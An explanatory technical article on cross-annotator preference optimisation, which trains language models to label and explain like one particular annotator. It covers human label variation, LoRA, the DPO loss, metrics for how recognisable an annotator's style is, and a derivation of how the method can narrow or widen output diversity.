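# Annotator-specific preference optimisation and the diversity of model outputs

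## Annotators, preference training and the kinds of diversity at stake

Annotator-specific preference optimisation trains a language model to label texts, and explain its labels, as one particular annotator would. Annotators are people who label the examples researchers use to train and test models. When several annotators have answered the same item, the training favours the target annotator's answer over another annotator's, even if the other answer is just as good. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* under the name cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO). In most of their tests, it made a model's outputs easier to recognise as the target annotator's. It may also make those outputs more repetitive, though this is harder to check than it seems.

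One annotator in the data tends to answer in a word or a fragment, such as "Irrelevant." or "No info about the murder." Another writes whole sentences about the evidence, with openings such as "The context mentions that". A model that learns from the first annotator should be terse and should write "Irrelevant." fairly often, because the annotator does. It would be too narrow if it wrote "Irrelevant." where the annotator would have written something else. A model that learns from the second annotator would be too narrow if it began every explanation the same way. A count of repeated words cannot distinguish a faithful model from a narrowed one without some idea of how the annotator writes and which outputs to compare.

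### Why annotators differ

Both annotators were doing natural language inference (NLI), which involves reading two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and deciding whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). People often choose different labels, and the usual remedy has been to take the majority label and treat the other labels as noise.

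In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued against that habit and introduced the term "human label variation". It refers to plausible variation in annotation that arises because the text is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree, or more than one answer is correct. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that two views cannot both hold. The term excludes slips of attention, which count as errors.

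To separate mistakes from genuine disagreement, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators label 500 items and write a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 label–explanation pairs, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 88.57% of their own pairs. All four rejected a pair about a text on Jesuits in Asia, including the person who wrote it, because the explanation referred to a speaker who "does not understand", which was plainly a mistake. But after the researchers removed the pairs that their own writers had rejected, the items still had 1.5 different labels on average. The items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so this figure is higher than it would be for ordinary text.

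The same data therefore contain both error and variation. Chen and colleagues use 1,855 VariErr annotations, but the writers upheld only 1,712 pairs, so CAPO probably treats some answers as valid alternatives even though their writers later took them back. Error and variation also occur together outside NLI. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between model answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

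*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) contrasts two views of labels. In the older view, each item *j* has a single true label, μ<sub>j</sub>. In the alternative, each annotator *i* has their own true label for that item, μ<sub>ij</sub>, which is the label they hold to be right. The label they actually give also reflects noise and the difficulty of the item. A model of one annotator should reproduce μ<sub>ij</sub> without the noise.

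### What explanations show that labels do not

An NLI label can take only three values, whereas an explanation can reflect a person's style. A model's explanations can also become templatic. Explanations reveal differences that labels do not show. For *LiTEx* (2025), a trained annotator sorted the explanations for 1,002 items into eight kinds of reasoning. All the explanations for an item supported the same label, yet on 613 items (61.2%) they fell into more than one kind. For one item, two people even highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one reasoned that people do not usually wear the two together and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. On a stricter reading, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) identified such differences behind a shared label on only 16 of 122 items.

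The differences also depend on the annotator. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the eight categories to the VariErr annotators. The annotator who wrote full sentences about the context pointed to missing information in 44% of explanations and used general world knowledge in about 14%, while another used such knowledge in 30%. The annotators also differed in how often they chose the neutral label, from 44% for the terse annotator to nearly 60% for another. Hong and colleagues also found the reverse case, in which two people give the same kind of reason but choose different labels. A model can therefore learn both reasoning and wording from the explanations, beyond what the label provides, though it may pick up the wording more readily.

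### Fine-tuning, adapters and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach a model a person's answers. The trainer supplies inputs with example answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the examples more probable.

Adjusting all the weights would produce a full-sized copy of the model for every annotator. Low-rank adaptation, proposed in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), avoids this. It freezes each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 32, the rank used in the CAPO experiments, this means learning 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged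 model. The corrections together are called an adapter. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of the large model GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes with adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. One base model can therefore serve many annotators, with a separate adapter for each.

SFT contains examples to follow and none to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adds the second kind. It trains on pairs of answers to the same input, one chosen and one rejected. Each pair has a loss ℓ, and training minimises the average of ℓ over all the pairs:

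$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad g(y) = \log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- *x* is the input, *y<sub>w</sub>* the chosen answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one (*w* and *l* for "win" and "lose").
- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* under the model in training, whose adjustable weights are θ.
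- π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model from which DPO starts.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive setting that the trainer picks.
- *g*(*y*) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for answer *y*.

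The quantity *g* measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. At the start the two models are identical, so *g* is zero for both answers and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as *g* for the chosen answer rises relative to *g* for the rejected one. A training step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, and it has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

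The reference model does two jobs. It puts the two answers on an equal footing: a long sentence is nearly always less probable than "Irrelevant.", simply because it has more tokens, and dividing by the reference probability cancels that head start. It also acts as an anchor. DPO comes from an older objective that maximises a reward and subtracts β times the model's divergence from the reference. The ideal solution to that objective is

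$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where *r* is the reward. A smaller β magnifies differences in reward and lets the solution move further from the reference. DPO has no separate penalty term; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the limit enters through π<sub>ref</sub> inside the loss. Among the reasons that Rafailov and colleagues give for having a limit at all is to maintain diversity and keep the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. The worry about narrowing is thus older than CAPO, and β is partly a response to it.

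The value of β strongly affects how far probabilities must shift to reach a given σ. For σ to reach 0.9, or odds of nine to one, with β = 1, the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one must grow by a factor of 9 from its value at the start of training. With β = 0.1, the value in the CAPO experiments, the factor is 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion. For an answer of thirty tokens, this takes little more than a doubling at each token. Training can also stop long before σ reaches 0.9. Chen and colleagues make a single pass over the pairs at a low learning rate, so β indicates how far the ideal solution is from the reference, but not how far their models moved.

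In ordinary DPO, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer people preferred and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one they rejected. CAPO instead uses the target annotator's answer as *y<sub>w</sub>* and another annotator's valid answer to the same item as *y<sub>l</sub>*. The labels now identify which answer is the target annotator's, so "rejected" no longer means worse.

### Four levels at which outputs can vary

"The model has become less diverse" can mean at least four things, depending on which texts one lays side by side.

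| Level | Texts to compare | Example of low variation |
|---|---|---|
| Within one output | The words and phrases of a single explanation | "It is not clear, because the context is not clear." |
| Per-input | Several explanations that one model gives for the same item | Sixteen attempts at one item all read "Irrelevant." |
| Across-input | The explanations that one model gives for different items | Items about taxes, a murder and a trade fair all get "It is not clear whether…" |
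| Across-annotator | The explanations from models of different annotators | The models of the terse and the wordy annotator both write "The context does not say." |

The definitions of per-input and across-input diversity come from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. Given a measure *D* of how varied a set of texts is, per-input diversity is the average of *D* over the 500 sets of 16. Across-input diversity is *D* applied to a single set containing the first output for each input.

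A model's outputs can be diverse at one level and not at another. A model that gives each item its own fixed, suitable answer has no per-input diversity but plenty across inputs. A model that chooses at random from the same sixteen stock phrases, whatever the item, can have high per-input diversity but produces at most sixteen different texts in 500. A third case is a problem for annotator models. If four models each have their own catchphrase and use it for every item, across-annotator diversity is high and a classifier can easily tell the models apart. They would therefore score well on recognisability, even though they have no across-input diversity.

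### One output per item

The method used to generate text also affects what an experimenter can measure. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can first sharpen or flatten. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

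Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Chen and colleagues generated at temperature 0, which gives one explanation per item for each annotator's model, and a second run would in principle return the same text. These outputs therefore leave per-input diversity unknown rather than zero, because a model that gives "Irrelevant." a probability of 99% produces the same greedy output as one that gives it 40% and spreads the rest thinly over other answers. The other three levels can still be measured.

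Greedy decoding can also create repetition that the model did not learn. Suppose an annotator writes "Irrelevant." for 40% of items of a certain kind and otherwise begins in many different ways, none of them nearly as common, and a model learns these proportions exactly. Over a hundred such items, the model will write "Irrelevant." about forty times under sampling but every time under greedy decoding. A fair test of whether preference training makes a model's outputs less diverse therefore has to compare the trained model with the SFT model under the same decoding method, and preferably under sampling as well as greedy decoding.

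### The trade-off as first stated

Chen and colleagues wrote in a short appendix paragraph in May 2026 that CAPO "could make outputs more templatic or repetitive" because it strengthens preferences for the target annotator's answers. They presented this as a possible side effect and did not claim to have shown it. This is a fair expectation, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports lower diversity alongside higher quality after ordinary post-training.

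They recommended reporting diversity diagnostics beside the recognisability scores, such as type-token ratio (different words as a share of all words), unique-output ratio (different outputs as a share of all outputs), repetition rate (the share of word sequences that have already occurred) or self-BLEU (how much each output overlaps with the others). They did not specify which texts to pool for each diagnostic, and that choice determines which of the four levels it measures.

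None of the four measures is enough on its own to distinguish a model that imitates an annotator's repetitiveness from one that exaggerates it. In R2, the second dataset in the CAPO experiments, annotators judge whether two questions are paraphrases, and one annotator explains many decisions with little more than "The same topic." or "Different topics". A good model of that annotator would also be repetitive, so it should score badly on almost any test of variety.

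Exaggeration can only be detected by comparing the model's output with the person's own record. If the terse annotator writes "Irrelevant." for 15 of 100 items, a model that writes it for about 15, and on much the same items, has matched the habit, while a model that writes it for 60 has exaggerated it and may well be easier to recognise as a result. ImiScore, the main recognisability score in the CAPO experiments, can exceed 1, the value at which a model is as recognisable as the real person. Chen and colleagues interpret values above 1 as increased recognisability, not more authentic behaviour, and warn against over-amplifying the markers that identify an annotator.

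## How a model is trained to write like one annotator

CAPO training starts with SFT on the target annotator's answers, followed by DPO on pairs that contrast those answers with other annotators' answers. Chen and colleagues ran both stages on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using two datasets with four annotators each. They trained a separate adapter for each of the sixteen combinations of model, dataset and annotator.

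### The two datasets

In VariErr, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and writes a label followed by a short explanation. In R2, it reads two questions from Quora and writes a whole-number score from −5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases), also followed by an explanation. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, released R2 under the name Par for a competition on learning from disagreement. In one of their examples, the four annotators gave the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4. Some of this spread probably comes from the annotators' scoring habits, since one R2 annotator gives low scores to 59.2% of the pairs and another gives high scores to 79.2%.

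Each dataset has 500 items. Chen and colleagues used 300 for training, 100 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 100 for testing. R2 supplies 300 training answers from each annotator, but VariErr has gaps and supplies only 251 to 282. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* that VariErr explanations average 13.9 words, so each VariErr adapter learns from fewer than 4,000 words of one person's explanations.

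### Learning a person's answers, then preferring them

In the first stage, each adapter trains only on its own annotator's answers. The prompt tells the model to follow its "learned language style and reasoning habits", which come from the adapter, and does not name the annotator. Chen and colleagues also tried a single adapter for all four annotators, with a label such as "Annotator_2" in the prompt, but its outputs for different annotators were much harder to tell apart. They suggest that the shared adapter learned an average of the four annotators and made little use of the label.

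In the second stage, DPO continues to train the same adapter, with a frozen copy of the SFT version as the reference model. The training pairs come from items that the target annotator and at least one other person answered. A VariErr item described by Weber-Genzel and colleagues shows how this works. The premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. The four annotators answered as follows:

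| Annotator | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | The context mentions how low the price may be but not how high. |
| 2 | Contradiction | The context gives 5 or 6 cents and not $5. |
| 3 | Neutral | The context does not give the maximum cost. |
| 4 | Entailment | A piece of newspaper costs 5 dollars. |

The explanations are paraphrased. For VariErr, CAPO pairs only answers with the same label, so this item would give annotator 1's adapter one pair, with annotator 1's explanation chosen and annotator 3's rejected. Annotator 3's adapter would get the same pair reversed, and the other two adapters would get no pair. All four annotators later judged both neutral explanations valid, so each answer is chosen or rejected only because of who wrote it.

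The same-label rule stops the second stage from rewarding label habits directly. The model writes the label *c* before the explanation *e*, so *g*, the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of DPO, splits into two parts:

$$g(c, e) = g(c) + g(e \mid c)$$

When both answers have the same label, *g*(*c*) is the same for both and cancels:

$$g(y_w) - g(y_l) = g(e_w \mid c) - g(e_l \mid c)$$

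Only the explanations affect the loss. If the labels did too, an adapter for someone who often chooses "neutral" could lower its loss by making that word more probable, and would learn little about how the person explains anything. The adapter still has label habits, which it learned during SFT.

Exact matches are rarer in R2, which has eleven possible scores, so CAPO accepts pairs whose scores differ by at most one point, which raises the number of candidate pairs from 992 to 1,874. The scores differ in the 882 added pairs, so the score term does not cancel and the model can still learn a slight preference for higher or lower scores. In VariErr, 1,736 of the 2,816 possible pairs (62%) share a label. Chen and colleagues had estimated about 40% from the label frequencies because they treated annotators' choices as independent, but annotators often agree.

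Neither rule requires the paired answers to be similar in length or wording. If the terse annotator writes "Irrelevant." and another writes a full sentence under the same label, the pair is allowed, and the adapter can lower its loss by favouring short answers or that word.

### How far the second stage goes

After balancing the pairs across annotators, Chen and colleagues trained each adapter with these settings. The numbers of updates follow from the other rows.

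| Setting | SFT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training data per annotator, VariErr | 251–282 answers | 425 pairs |
| Training data per annotator, R2 | 300 answers | 369 pairs |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Examples per update | 16 | 8 |
| Updates, approximately | 80–95 | 45–55 |
| β | none | 0.1 |

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. CAPO uses a twentieth of SFT's learning rate and makes fewer updates, so it probably changes the weights far less.

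Small changes in probability can still have visible effects, because Chen and colleagues generated all the outputs by greedy decoding. Suppose that, on many similar items, the SFT model gives one opening a probability of 31% and another 30%. A shift of two points towards the second opening would change the output on all of those items, but would hardly be noticeable under sampling. Conversely, a large shift towards an opening that was already the most probable would not change the greedy output.

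### Recognising a writer from a group of explanations

Testing whether a model writes like a particular annotator requires a way to recognise that annotator's writing, and a single explanation is often not enough. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the annotator, using human answers to 250 VariErr items, and tested them on answers to the other 250. A classifier that used surface features such as length and punctuation was right 50.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

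A classifier that used embeddings of the whole item and answer did worse, at 41.9%. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two explanations of an item about taxes have similar embeddings whoever wrote them, which makes it hard to tell the writers apart.

Chen and colleagues therefore removed part of the topic. They computed one embedding for the input, *E*<sub>0</sub>, and another for the label and explanation, *E*<sub>2</sub>, and scaled both to length 1. They then subtracted the part of *E*<sub>2</sub> that points in the same direction as *E*<sub>0</sub> and scaled the remainder back to length 1:

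$$E_4 = \text{norm}\big(E_2 - (E_2 \cdot E_0)\,E_0\big)$$

If each vector had two numbers instead of hundreds, *E*<sub>0</sub> could be (1, 0) and *E*<sub>2</sub> could be (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product *E*<sub>2</sub> · *E*<sub>0</sub> is 0.6, so the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8). Scaling this to length 1 gives *E*<sub>4</sub> = (0, 1), which has no component in the direction of the input. Subtracting *E*<sub>0</sub> itself would give (−0.4, 0.8), which still has a component in that direction, but a negative one.

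Chen and colleagues checked how much of the topic remained in each version by using a linear model to predict the input's embedding from it. The embedding of the item and answer together accounted for 49.9% of the variation in the VariErr inputs, and *E*<sub>4</sub> accounted for 4.5%. The test detects only linear traces, and they do not regard *E*<sub>4</sub> as free of content. *E*<sub>4</sub> still raised accuracy on single explanations to only 56.5%.

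Averaging helped much more. The researchers drew groups of explanations by the same annotator, averaged their *E*<sub>4</sub> embeddings, and trained and tested classifiers on the averages:

| Explanations per group | VariErr accuracy | R2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100% |

(The first VariErr figure differs slightly from 56.5% because the groups are random draws.) One can think of each embedding as the sum of a part that reflects the writer's habits, which is much the same in every explanation by that writer, and a part that reflects the item, which points in a different direction each time. Averaging *m* explanations keeps the habits and shrinks the item parts by a factor of about √*m*, or roughly seven for a group of 50.

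The habits also persist across items more than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names among each item's explanations 5,000 times. In VariErr, the true names accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variation in each surface feature, compared with 0.6% for shuffled names. In R2, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%.

Averaging the embeddings and scaling the result to length 1 removes most of the information about how varied a writer's explanations are. Suppose one writer produces two explanations whose embeddings point 60 degrees to either side of some direction, and another produces two identical explanations that point exactly in that direction. The first average has length 0.5 and the second has length 1, which reflects the difference in variety, but scaling makes the two averages identical. A model that always wrote the annotator's most typical explanation could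 therefore look much like the annotator. It might even look more consistent than the annotator, since its groups would vary less.

### Scoring the imitation

The main scores come from applying a classifier of this kind to groups of 20 generated explanations. Group-classifier confidence is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the intended annotator. It is more sensitive than accuracy because a classifier can be right every time whether it assigns the intended annotator a probability of 0.6 or 0.95.

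High confidence could also mean that everything the method generates resembles one annotator, whoever the target is. ImiScore corrects for this and sets the result on a human scale:

$$\text{ImiScore} = \frac{t - o}{h - o}$$

Each letter stands for the classifier's average probability for the target annotator, *a*, on a different set of texts:

- *t* is the average for outputs that the method generates for annotator *a*.
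- *o* is the average for outputs that the same method generates for the other annotators.
- *h* is the average for annotator *a*'s own explanations.

Suppose the classifier assigns annotator *a* a probability of 0.80 for outputs meant to imitate *a*, 0.10 for outputs meant to imitate others, and 0.90 for *a*'s own explanations. The ImiScore is (0.80 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.875. If the probability for the imitations of *a* were 0.10, the score would be 0. If it were 0.94, the score would be 1.05, because the classifier would attribute the imitations to *a* with higher probability than *a*'s own explanations.

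The embeddings include the label or score, so the classifier can use labelling habits as well as writing habits. When Chen and colleagues removed everything a linear model could predict from 20 surface features, the classifier still identified human groups almost perfectly, but some of the differences between CAPO and SFT outputs shrank. They therefore interpret the scores as measuring a mixture of reasoning and style.

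Feature KL compares those 20 features directly. They include the length of an explanation, its type-token ratio, its use of words such as "might", and how many of the input's words it reuses. For each feature, the researchers sort the human explanations into bins and record the share in each bin, *p*(*b*). They do the same for the generated explanations to get *q*(*b*), and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

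$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_b p(b)\,\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

Feature KL is the average divergence over the 20 features, and 0 is a perfect match. If an annotator uses the first person in 30% of explanations and the model does so in 10%, the divergence for that feature is 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15. If the model's rate falls to 1%, the divergence rises to 0.78, but it is only 0.31 when the annotator's rate is 1% and the model's is 30%. Feature KL penalises a model most for dropping something the annotator often does, which makes it useful for detecting some kinds of narrowing.

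However, it treats each feature separately and never compares the words of one output with those of another. A model could match the annotator's range of lengths and type-token ratios while beginning every explanation with "It is not clear whether". The type-token ratio here covers a single explanation, so it does not measure repetition across items.

The last score uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as a judge. It receives an item, one generated answer and the four human answers to that item in shuffled order, and picks the human answer that the generated one most resembles. Its instructions are to consider the label, meaning, reasoning and wording. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which it picks the target annotator's answer, and guessing would give 25%. The task is hard on VariErr because several annotators often cite the same evidence for the same label. The order of the answers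 had little effect on the comparison between CAPO and SFT. Because the judge works on one item at a time, it cannot detect when a model repeats the same answer across items.

### Choosing a checkpoint by recognisability

During CAPO training, Chen and colleagues saved a version of each adapter, called a checkpoint, every ten updates, which gave roughly five candidates over a run of about 50 updates. They used each checkpoint to generate explanations for the development items and ran a classifier on groups of 20 explanations to predict which annotator wrote them. They chose the checkpoint whose groups the classifier attributed to the target annotator with the highest confidence, instead of the usual choice, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the development items.

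They kept this classifier separate from the one used for the reported scores. They trained the selection classifier only on human answers to the training items and the reporting classifier on human answers from all three splits, so selection used no test data. But both classifiers use the same kind of embedding and the same group size, so selection favours checkpoints that are likely to do well on the reported confidence and ImiScore. Judge accuracy is a more independent check because it isn't used in selection.

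Selecting checkpoints by recognisability could also reduce diversity. If a later checkpoint is easier to recognise because it uses the annotator's favourite phrases more often, it will rank higher, since the rule does not penalise repetition. A simple precaution would be to count repeated outputs at every checkpoint as well. MaiNLP's *CAPO*, the public repository of the Munich research group behind the method, lists both outputs and code among its contents, so others should be able to make these counts on the published results.

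### Writing like someone and pleasing them

Most preference training aims to produce answers that people like, but people may like answers they would never write themselves, so a model trained on someone's choices may not sound like them. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, trained a model to write comments on students' work in a university course. Teaching assistants saw two AI-written comments for each student answer and could choose one, edit one or write their own. If they chose a comment without changing it, it became the preferred text and the other became the rejected text. If they edited a comment or wrote their own, their version became the preferred text in two pairs, each with one of the AI-written comments as the rejected text.

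The assistants wrote many of the preferred comments themselves. In the four assignments without technical problems, they wrote their own feedback between 49.2% and 71.2% of the time. But the training pooled the choices of more than ten assistants, so the model learned what the team found acceptable rather than how any one assistant writes. The evaluation also measured general preference. Ten current and former staff members compared comments without knowing their source and preferred the trained model's to those of GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, by 56.8% to 40.2%. They did not have to say which assistant a comment sounded like. CAPO could do badly on such a test and still succeed at imitating individual annotators, since readers might not like a faithful imitation of the terse annotator.

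Other methods do try to capture one person's writing, but they contrast it with text from a model. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduces DITTO, which takes fewer than ten examples from a user and treats them as better than anything the model writes, including outputs from earlier rounds of training. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) also uses a model to generate rejected answers, because a user's history contains no examples of what the user would not write. In both methods, the pairs contain every difference between the person and the model, including many that would also separate most other people from the model. CAPO's rejected answers come from people doing the same task, so its pairs put more weight on what separates one annotator from the other three. However, CAPO needs several people to answer the same items.

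Whether human-written rejected answers work better in general is unclear. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write book reviews in the style of particular users, and compared rejected texts written by other users with ones written by a model. Ordinary DPO scored 0.360 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the user's actual review, when the rejected texts were other users' real reviews, and 0.332 when they were model-written. Two other ways of selecting pairs did slightly better with the model-written reviews. In the main experiments, which used model-written rejected texts, ordinary DPO usually did worse than SFT, and on research abstracts the score fell from 0.367 to 0.249. Jin and colleagues made five passes at a learning rate fifty times that of CAPO, so their result partly shows the risk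 of heavier training.

Sarumi and colleagues also modelled individual annotators, but without preference pairs, by training one system on all four VariErr annotators. The system represents each person by a learned list of 64 numbers and their age, gender, nationality and education, which it gives to a model that writes the explanations. Three of the four annotators are Chinese master's students in their early or mid-twenties, so the personal details can add little beyond telling four known people apart. The researchers scored each explanation by its similarity to the one the annotator had written for the same item. A model can raise this score by making the right point about an item, even in words that any of the four might have used.

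## Why preferring one annotator's answers can narrow what the model writes

CAPO raises the probability of an answer according to how much more often the target annotator gives it than the other annotators do. How often the target annotator gives it overall matters less. The model will therefore tend to overuse a phrasing that the target annotator favours and the others seldom use. But if the target annotator's most common phrasing is even more common among the others, the model will tend to drop it, which may make its outputs more varied.

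### The ideal solution

For a single item and label, let *p<sub>a</sub>*(*y*) be the probability that the target annotator would write answer *y*, and *p<sub>o</sub>*(*y*) the probability that one of the other annotators would. In each training pair, the chosen answer comes from *p<sub>a</sub>* and the rejected answer from *p<sub>o</sub>*. Among the pairs that contain two particular answers, *y* and *y*′, the odds that *y* is the chosen one are

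$$\frac{p_a(y)\,p_o(y')}{p_a(y')\,p_o(y)}.$$

DPO amounts to predicting which answer in each pair is the chosen one. Its predicted odds for *y* are exp(β[*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*′)]), where *g* is again the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of DPO. The average loss is lowest when the predicted odds match the true odds, which means that

$$\beta\,[g(y)-g(y')] = \log\frac{p_a(y)}{p_o(y)} - \log\frac{p_a(y')}{p_o(y')}.$$

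For this to hold for every two answers, *g*(*y*) must equal log(*p<sub>a</sub>*(*y*)/*p<sub>o</sub>*(*y*))/β plus a constant. Undoing the logarithm gives the ideal solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_a(y)}{p_o(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that, at the DPO optimum, the ratio between two answers' probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model, multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β.

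Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reach the same result from the other direction. They start with the model one would like to end up with, π\*, and ask which rejected answers would produce it. Their Theorem L.1 states that if the chosen answers come from the reference model, the rejected answers must come from a distribution π<sub>*l*</sub> that satisfies

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

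Solving for π\*, with *p<sub>a</sub>* in place of π<sub>ref</sub> and *p<sub>o</sub>* in place of π<sub>*l*</sub>, gives *p<sub>a</sub>*(*p<sub>a</sub>*/*p<sub>o</sub>*)<sup>1/β</sup>.

The derivation assumes that there are unlimited pairs, so the odds in the data equal the true odds. It also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. The version with *p<sub>a</sub>* in front further assumes that the reference model writes exactly like the target annotator. CAPO approximates this by using the SFT model as the reference, but a few hundred answers are unlikely to teach a model someone's exact habits. Any mismatch between the reference model and the annotator carries over to the ideal solution.

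### An example that narrows and one that does not

Suppose that an annotator has three ways of phrasing a certain kind of explanation and that the other annotators use the same three in slightly different proportions. With β = 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10:

| Phrasing | Target, *p<sub>a</sub>* | Others, *p<sub>o</sub>* | *p<sub>a</sub>*/*p<sub>o</sub>* | Tenth power | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
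| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 3.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The last column is *p<sub>a</sub>* multiplied by the tenth power and rescaled to add up to 1. The annotator uses phrasing A 40% of the time, and the ideal model uses it 80%.

Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Here it falls from 1.08 to 0.57 nats, equivalent to going from 2.9 equally likely phrasings to 1.8.

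The preferences behind this change are weak. A is chosen in only 58% of the pairs that contain both A and C, which gives odds of 1.37 to 1. But with β = 0.1, the model matches these odds only if A becomes 1.37<sup>10</sup>, or about 23.5, times as probable relative to C as it was at the start.

In a second example, the annotator uses one phrasing 60% of the time and four others 10% of the time each. The other annotators use the first phrasing 90% of the time and the other four 2.5% each. The first phrasing has a ratio of 0.67, and each of the other four has a ratio of 4. At β = 0.1, the ideal model gives the first phrasing a probability of about one in 40 million and splits the rest equally among the other four. Entropy rises from 1.23 to 1.39 nats, so the model's output is more diverse, but the model imitates the annotator much less accurately because it almost never uses the annotator's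 most common phrasing.

The value of β determines how strongly the ideal solution exaggerates these differences:

| β | A's share, first example | Entropy, first example | Commonest phrasing's share, second example | Entropy, second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | below 0.0001 | 1.39 |
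| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.23 | below 0.0001 | 1.39 |

In the first example, entropy falls steadily as β gets smaller. In the second, it peaks at β = 1, where all five phrasings happen to be equally likely, and then falls towards the entropy of four equally likely phrasings.

The second example depends on a tie. If the others use the four rarer phrasings 2%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 3% of the time instead of 2.5% each, the ideal model at β = 0.1 gives 81% of the probability to the first of the four. Entropy falls to 0.65 nats, well below the annotator's own 1.23. At β = 1, it would still rise above the annotator's, to 1.60. As β shrinks, the ideal model concentrates on the answers with the highest ratio, and it stays diverse only if several answers are nearly tied. Exact ties are probably rare in real writing. The objective therefore amplifies what is distinctive about the annotator's answers, which often lowers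 diversity but doesn't have to.

In a synthetic experiment, Won and colleagues used the same loss to make a model's distribution either more concentrated or flatter. They drew the chosen answers from a reference distribution over 32 options. They drew the rejected answers from a flatter distribution than the reference when they wanted the model to become more concentrated, and from a more concentrated one when they wanted it to become flatter. DPO came close to the intended distribution across the settings they tried. By analogy, an annotator who is more predictable than the others should yield an even more predictable model, and a less predictable annotator should yield a more varied one. This assumes that all annotators rank the phrasings in the same order, which isn't true when they have different favourites.

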